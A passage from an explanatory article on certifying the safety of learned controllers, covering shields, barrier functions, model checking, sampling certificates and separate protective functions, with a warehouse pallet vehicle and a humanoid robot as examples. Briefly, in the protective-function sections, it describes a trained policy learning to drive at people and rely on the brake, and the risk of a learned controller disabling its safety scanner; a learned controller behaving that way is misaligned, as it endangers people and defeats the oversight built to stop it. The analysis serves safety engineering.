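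The proof also holds only for the model. In Alshiekh and colleagues' game, any behaviour that the model excludes counts as a win for the controller, so the shield offers no protection against it. If engineers build the shield for a dry floor and someone spills oil, a vehicle at speed 3 with a gap of 3 causes an incursion after a single slip. Perception is probably a bigger problem. The shield in the example receives the true gap, but a real one relies on sensors, and if a rack hides a person, it will let the vehicle accelerate towards them. The hourly target then applies to how often the model or the sensor reading is wrong.

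### Shields with a risk allowance

A designer may be willing to accept some risk of slipping. Suppose each move has a $10^{-4}$ chance of carrying the vehicle one cell too far. Let $\beta(s)$ be the smallest probability of an incursion that any policy can achieve from state $s$. It is 1 in unsafe states, and elsewhere it satisfies

$$\beta(s)=\min_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\beta(s').$$

At speed 3 with a gap of 3, a slip on either of the two braking moves causes an incursion, so $\beta$ is about $2\times10^{-4}$. With a gap of 4, both moves must slip to cause an incursion, so $\beta$ is $10^{-8}$. With a gap of 5, $\beta$ is zero.

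Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add a risk allowance to the state, starting at the permitted probability $p$. With each action, the controller assigns a new allowance to every possible next state. The average of the new allowances may not exceed the current one, and no state may receive less than its $\beta$. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most $p$, during and after training.

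If a delivery has an allowance of $10^{-8}$, the vehicle may be at speed 3 with a gap of 4, but this uses up the whole allowance. If the first braking move doesn't slip, the allowance falls to zero, and the vehicle must stay in states with $\beta=0$ for the rest of the delivery.

The guarantee holds only if the transition probabilities that matter for safety are known. If slips are ten times as common as the designer believed, the risk at a gap of 4 is a hundred times the allowance. The calculated $\beta$ must also never be below the true value. The standard iterative method approaches that value from below, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use variants that give an upper bound.

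Könighofer and colleagues' shield looks a limited number of steps ahead and blocks actions that are much riskier than the safest one available. The limited lookahead makes it practical to compute the shield while the system runs, and the controller always has a permitted action because the shield never blocks the safest one. But the permitted risks accumulate. If the safest option at each of 100 decisions an hour has a one-in-a-million risk of an incursion, a vehicle that obeys the shield can still cause $10^{-4}$ incursions per hour.

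*ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) is a version for unknown environments that replaces the known probabilities with a learned estimate of future cost. Its bound on the expected cost depends on the accuracy of that estimate. For the pallet vehicle, an error of one in a million in the estimate would be a hundred times the allowance for a delivery.

### Barrier functions

Real vehicles move continuously, so engineers often replace the table of safe states with a barrier function. This is a formula whose value is zero or more wherever the vehicle can still stay safe. For a gap of $d$ metres, a speed $v$ and a guaranteed braking rate $b$, a natural choice is the gap minus the braking distance:

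$$h=d-\frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

To keep $h$ from falling below zero, the controller can obey the rule $\dot h\ge-\alpha h$, where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a constant. This lets $h$ fall quickly while it is large but not at all once it reaches zero. At 2 metres per second, with $b=1$ metre per second squared and $\alpha=1$ per second, the rule gives:

| Gap | $h$ | What the rule permits |
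|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 3 m | Accelerating at up to 0.5 m/s² |
| 3 m | 1 m | Braking at 0.5 m/s² or harder |
| 2 m | 0 m | Only full braking |

A filter can apply this rule to a learned controller's commands, changing each one as little as possible. As with a shield, the proof depends on the model being accurate. If worn brakes provide a deceleration of only 0.8 metres per second squared, a vehicle that starts braking at the last permitted moment stops half a metre inside the occupied area.

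For random disturbances, the corresponding proof uses a non-negative function $B$ that is at least 1 in every unsafe state and never increases on average as the vehicle drives. Such a function is called a supermartingale, and a classical inequality shows that the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most its starting value. In the aisle example, $\beta$ has this property if the controller always takes the safest action. A function that starts at $10^{-8}$ would prove, without any test runs, that the probability of reaching an unsafe state during a delivery is at most $10^{-8}$, provided that the model's disturbances match the real ones.

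### Model checking a hazard rate

Engineers can also calculate a hazard rate directly from a model. Probabilistic model checking calculates an event's probability numerically from every transition in the model, so rare events don't require extra runs. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) lists assessing safety integrity levels as one use of the method. To find a rate per hour, analysts usually build a continuous-time Markov chain, in which each failure or repair happens at a constant rate. An early study compared two airbag designs against safety standards this way and identified the causes of the violations. Very low probabilities still take a lot of computation because they require high numerical accuracy.

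Such a model represents a learned component by an error probability that someone has to supply. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) analysed obstacle detection for driverless freight trains travelling at up to 120 kilometres per hour. Their target was a tolerable hazard rate of $10^{-7}$ per hour, the same as the pallet vehicle's limit. From published performance data, they concluded that a learned detector without redundancy cannot meet this target.

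The design pairs a neural network with a conventional image-processing program, and the pair reports an obstacle if either one does. Three such pairs vote, and the train treats the track as clear only if all three report no obstacle. Under the stated assumptions, the calculated hazard rate is below $10^{-7}$ per hour, even with cameras as the only sensors.

Gleirscher and colleagues sort the images that the network recognises as obstacles into classes to estimate its remaining errors. Testers draw obstacle images at random from a large database until every class has appeared. If many images fit no class, the engineers retrain the network and start again. Drawing every class at least once takes an average of about 520 images if there are 100 equally common classes, and at least a million if one class makes up only a millionth of the images. An obstacle missing from the database never appears.

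The result also depends on the detectors failing independently. Suppose each of the six misses one obstacle in 100. If they fail independently, all six miss the same obstacle only once in $10^{12}$ obstacles. But if fog blinds every camera for one obstacle in 100,000, the combined miss rate is at least $10^{-5}$. Gleirscher and colleagues require a statistical test of independence, but for very rare joint failures, this test has the problem Butler and Finelli described for voting programs.

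They also leave uncertain values in the model as symbols, so engineers can insert reliable numbers later. In the aisle example with slip probability $q$, the calculation would return $q^2$ for a gap of 4 at speed 3, so engineers can see directly how an error in $q$ affects the result.

### Certifying "almost surely" from samples

Most of these methods assume that the transition probabilities are known. In *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (October 2026) asked whether a certifier can prove, from samples alone, that a system following a fixed policy reaches a target with probability one. For the vehicle, this target could be its charging dock.

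Their certificate is a ranking supermartingale, a function $V$ that is never negative and satisfies

$$V(s)\ge\mathbb{E}[V(s')]+\varepsilon$$

in every state outside the target, for some fixed $\varepsilon>0$. The value therefore falls by at least $\varepsilon$ per step on average. Since it can't fall below zero, the vehicle must eventually arrive. The expected number of steps left before arrival is one such function.

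The first result is that no number of samples that depends only on the size of the problem and the required confidence is enough to determine whether a target is reachable. Suppose the only way to the target is a transition with a probability of $10^{-7}$ per step. Until that transition appears in the samples, the certifier cannot distinguish the process from one in which the target is unreachable. Seeing it with 95% probability takes about $3\times10^7$ samples, the same number as in the $3/n$ bound for failure-free tests, and a less likely transition would take more.

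A guarantee becomes possible if the certifier knows a lower bound $p_{\min}$ on the probability of every transition that can happen. The algorithm estimates the transition probabilities from samples and calculates $V$ from the estimates. With probability at least $1-\delta$, $V$ is a correct certificate for the real process.

The number of samples needed grows exponentially with $D$, the largest number of steps that any state takes to reach the target by its shortest route. With $p_{\min}=0.01$ and $D=5$, the total error in the estimated probabilities must be below about $3\times10^{-13}$, which would take around $10^{25}$ samples with ordinary sampling.

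Certificates may remain valid after small changes to the model more often than the theory can guarantee. In tests on seven small processes, the largest with 100 states, the certificate calculated on one model was still valid on a slightly altered one every time, although the theory guaranteed this in only four cases.

"Almost surely" describes the vehicle's behaviour, while $\delta$ describes the reliability of the certification procedure. With $\delta=0.05$, up to one run in 20 may produce an invalid certificate, and nothing limits how badly the policy behaves in that case. Reducing $\delta$ takes relatively few extra samples, since the number required depends on $\delta$ only through its logarithm.

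A false assumption about $p_{\min}$ is a more serious danger, because $\delta$ doesn't cover it. If the certifier assumes that every possible event has a probability of at least one in 1,000 per step, but people walk out from behind a rack once in a million steps, the guarantee doesn't apply.

A certificate that a vehicle will reach its dock with probability one does not show that it will avoid harm on the way, because the vehicle can drive through a group of people and still reach the dock. If the model treats an incursion as a dead end, no such certificate exists, because it requires every state to lead to the target. Akshay and colleagues cite related certificates for safety properties, but those require a known model.

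### Proving most inputs and sampling the rest

*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, September 2026) combines proof with testing. Its tool, DiSE, divides a program's possible inputs into regions. For each region, a solver tries to prove that the program behaves the same way on every input in it. If the solver fails, DiSE runs the program on inputs sampled from that region.

In the introductory example for DiSE, a monitoring program can fail only for inputs of 50 or more, which make up 0.57% of inputs under the assumed distribution. The solver rules out failure for the other 99.43% in one call. DiSE then samples only from the remaining inputs, where each run is about 176 times as informative as a run on an ordinary input.

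If a fraction $w$ of inputs remains unproved and the permitted failure probability is $\tau$, the zero-failure formula requires about

$$n=\frac{3w}{\tau}$$

failure-free runs from the unproved region at 95% confidence. For $\tau=10^{-9}$ per run:

| Share of inputs left unproved | Failure-free runs needed |
|---|---|
| All | $3\times10^9$ |
| One in a thousand | $3\times10^6$ |
| One in a million | 3,000 |
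| One in a billion or fewer | None |

Ray and Thakkar derived this budget from the formula rather than from an experiment. In tests on 126 benchmark programs, DiSE found the exact failure rate for 59, and its median margin of error was 0.003. The current version handles only deterministic programs with independent integer inputs, and it assumes that the distribution of those inputs is known exactly. It could not handle a steering network that uses camera images, because pixels depend heavily on their neighbours.

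A shield could make the same idea usable for the vehicle. Suppose engineers prove that no incursion can happen while the sensors report every person correctly, and show that the sensors do so in all but one encounter in 1,000. To support the limit of $5\times10^{-9}$ incursions per encounter, they would then need 600,000 incursion-free encounters with faulty readings, rather than 600 million ordinary ones. At ten seconds each, that is about 70 days of testing instead of 190 years.

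Much of the argument now depends on the figure of one in 1,000. If the sensors are wrong in one encounter in 100, the bound on the incursion rate is ten times higher. The argument also requires the faulty readings in the test to occur in the same proportions as in the warehouse, and the engineers may not know all the ways the sensors can go wrong.

### Giving the target to a protective function

Engineers usually leave the ordinary controller out of the safety claim. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (Carrone, 2016), which describes practice at the SLAC accelerator laboratory in California, explains that functional safety standards recommend a separate protection system over safety functions inside the normal control system. For the pallet vehicle, the protection system could be a laser scanner that monitors the path ahead and a brake that engages when the scanner detects someone.

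A dangerous mistake by the learned controller is then a demand on the protective function, and an incursion happens only if that function fails too. If the controller causes $10^{-4}$ dangerous demands per hour and the protective function fails on one demand in 1,000, the incursion rate is

$$10^{-4}\times10^{-3}=10^{-7}\ \text{per hour}.$$

Supporting the first figure at 95% confidence takes about 30,000 hours of testing without a dangerous demand, a thousandth of what the full limit requires. For the second figure, engineers calculate the hardware's failure probability in the usual way and can also run about 3,000 staged emergencies.

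If both figures come from tests at 95% confidence, the chance that both bounds are correct could be as low as 90%. To claim 95% for the product, the manufacturer could test each figure at 97.5%, which takes about 37,000 hours and 3,700 emergencies. The product must also be strictly less than $10^{-7}$, so one of the two figures has to be slightly better than the example assumes.

The strict target, a probability of failure on demand below $10^{-3}$ (SIL 3), now applies to a scanner and a brake, which certifiers know how to assess. The learned controller can have a failure rate ten times the upper limit of the SIL 1 band. This corresponds to usage level D in TR 5469, where the AI is outside the safety function.

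This arrangement also makes retraining much easier. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles completes 30,000 hours in 30 hours, so a monthly release could have enough evidence by its second day. Steering hardware failures also become demands on the brake, so they add almost nothing to the incursion rate.

Frequent testing helps the protective function as well. If undetected dangerous failures occur at a rate $\lambda_{DU}$ and mechanics test the function fully every $\tau$ hours, its average probability of failure on demand is approximately

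$$\mathrm{PFD}\approx\frac{\lambda_{DU}\,\tau}{2}.$$

With yearly tests, a PFD of $10^{-3}$ allows about $2.3\times10^{-7}$ such failures per hour. Daily tests would reduce the same equipment's PFD to about $3\times10^{-6}$, but only for failures that the test can reveal, which would not include a scanner being mounted too high to detect a kneeling person.

The multiplication works only while demands are rare. A rate of $10^{-4}$ per hour is about 0.9 demands a year, just within the standard's low-demand category. If the controller made a dangerous mistake every hour, a broken brake would face a demand almost at once, long before the next test. The incursion rate would then be close to the brake's dangerous failure rate, which would have to be below $10^{-7}$ per hour, and the learned controller's record would hardly matter. Conventional driverless trucks work roughly like this.

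### When the protective function fails at the wrong moment

The protective function can be much more likely to fail when the learned controller has just made a dangerous mistake than its average failure probability suggests, and the incursion rate depends on this conditional probability. Suppose a half-loaded pallet hides a kneeling person from both the controller's camera and the scanner, and such cases make up 1% of dangerous demands. The protective function then fails on about 1.1% of demands, and the incursion rate is $1.1\times10^{-6}$ per hour, eleven times the limit, even though every component works as specified.

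A copy of the controller would be a poor backup for the same reason. Carrone recounts the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, when two identical guidance computers ran the same software and the same number overflow shut down both within a fraction of a second. A laser scanner that measures distance is less likely to make the same mistakes as a camera network, but engineers still have to check for a shared power supply and for any way the learned controller could switch off or reconfigure the scanner.

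Training can also create a dependence. If a policy learns with the brake active and loses little reward when the brake intervenes, it may learn to drive at people and let the brake stop it, as with the shielded policies. Engineers should therefore measure the demand rate with the exact policy they will install.

The protective function must also be able to detect the hazard. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) explains that a monitor can be a simple alarm if engineers can clearly specify what is unsafe. If they have only examples of correct and incorrect behaviour, the monitor must predict whether the learned component is right. Some monitors look for unusual activation patterns inside a network, but the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) warns that their reliability is not guaranteed.

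In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a vision network for aircraft landing made errors on about 20% of images. Monitors that checked for conditions outside the intended range and for images unlike the training data reduced this to 12.7%. They still missed nearly two-thirds of the errors, while a protective function with a PFD of $10^{-3}$ misses an average of one demand in 1,000. The monitors' availability cost, the study's measure of lost useful output, was 0.275.

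A person in the vehicle's path is much easier to detect than a misread image, but the vehicle also needs room to stop. At 2 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and the braking rate used earlier, it needs 2.4 metres. If someone steps out from behind a rack 2 metres ahead, even a perfect scanner can't prevent the incursion. Certifiers have to count such cases as failures on demand, or require the vehicle to slow down near racks.

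### A machine that cannot simply stop

Finally, the system must have a safe state to go to. A pallet truck is safe once it has stopped, and it stays stopped without power, but a drone in flight has no equivalent state. One solution, the simplex architecture, switches from the learned controller to a simpler, verified one before the system leaves the region where the verified controller can keep it safe. This works if engineers can build such a controller and calculate that region.

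*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, August 2026) describes a protective system for a Unitree G1 humanoid that moves small cubes in a workspace of 3 by 1.5 metres. When a light curtain detects someone entering, a safety controller sends the robot a radio command to stop walking and remain standing. The system doesn't cut the robot's power because the robot would fall over.

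The study, by engineers at Siemens, compares this with a conventional emergency stop:

| Part of the safety function | Conventional emergency stop, dangerous failures per hour | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $9.1\times10^{-10}$ | Can be calculated by existing methods |
| Safety controller | $5.0\times10^{-9}$ | Can be calculated by existing methods |
| Reaction | $1.45\times10^{-9}$, from two switches that cut the power | Unknown |
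| Total | $7.35\times10^{-9}$ | Unknown |

The humanoid replaces the two power switches with a radio receiver on an ordinary computer and the manufacturer's balancing policy. Nobody has established a failure rate for either, so the complete safety function has no established failure rate, however reliable the light curtain is.

Ding and colleagues interrupted communication with the moving robot in four ways, three times each. The robot came to a stable stand within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds in all 12 trials. With 95% confidence, 12 successes show only that the failure probability is below about 22%, and that bound is too high to meet any SIL band.

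They give a worst-case response time of about 1.1 seconds, most of it the robot's stopping time. That total appears to include the normal radio delay of up to 39 milliseconds. With the configured timeout of up to 192 milliseconds, the listed delays add up to about 1.3 seconds, which matches the slowest trial. At the standard walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, a person covers about 2 metres in that time, more than the shorter side of the workspace. The required distance is greater if the robot is walking towards the person.

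The robot can't always stop immediately, either. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot has to finish the step first, and stopping too abruptly can itself cause a fall. Even after a successful stop, the robot must keep balancing for as long as someone is nearby. Balancing is a continuous function, so its target limits failures per hour. If a learned policy does the balancing, that hourly target again applies to a learned controller.

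Ding and colleagues recommend limiting the robot's walking speed and adding physical protection against falls. A manufacturer could, for example, keep people out of the area that a falling robot can reach. The robot could then fall without hurting anyone, so a conventional safety function could simply cut its power.
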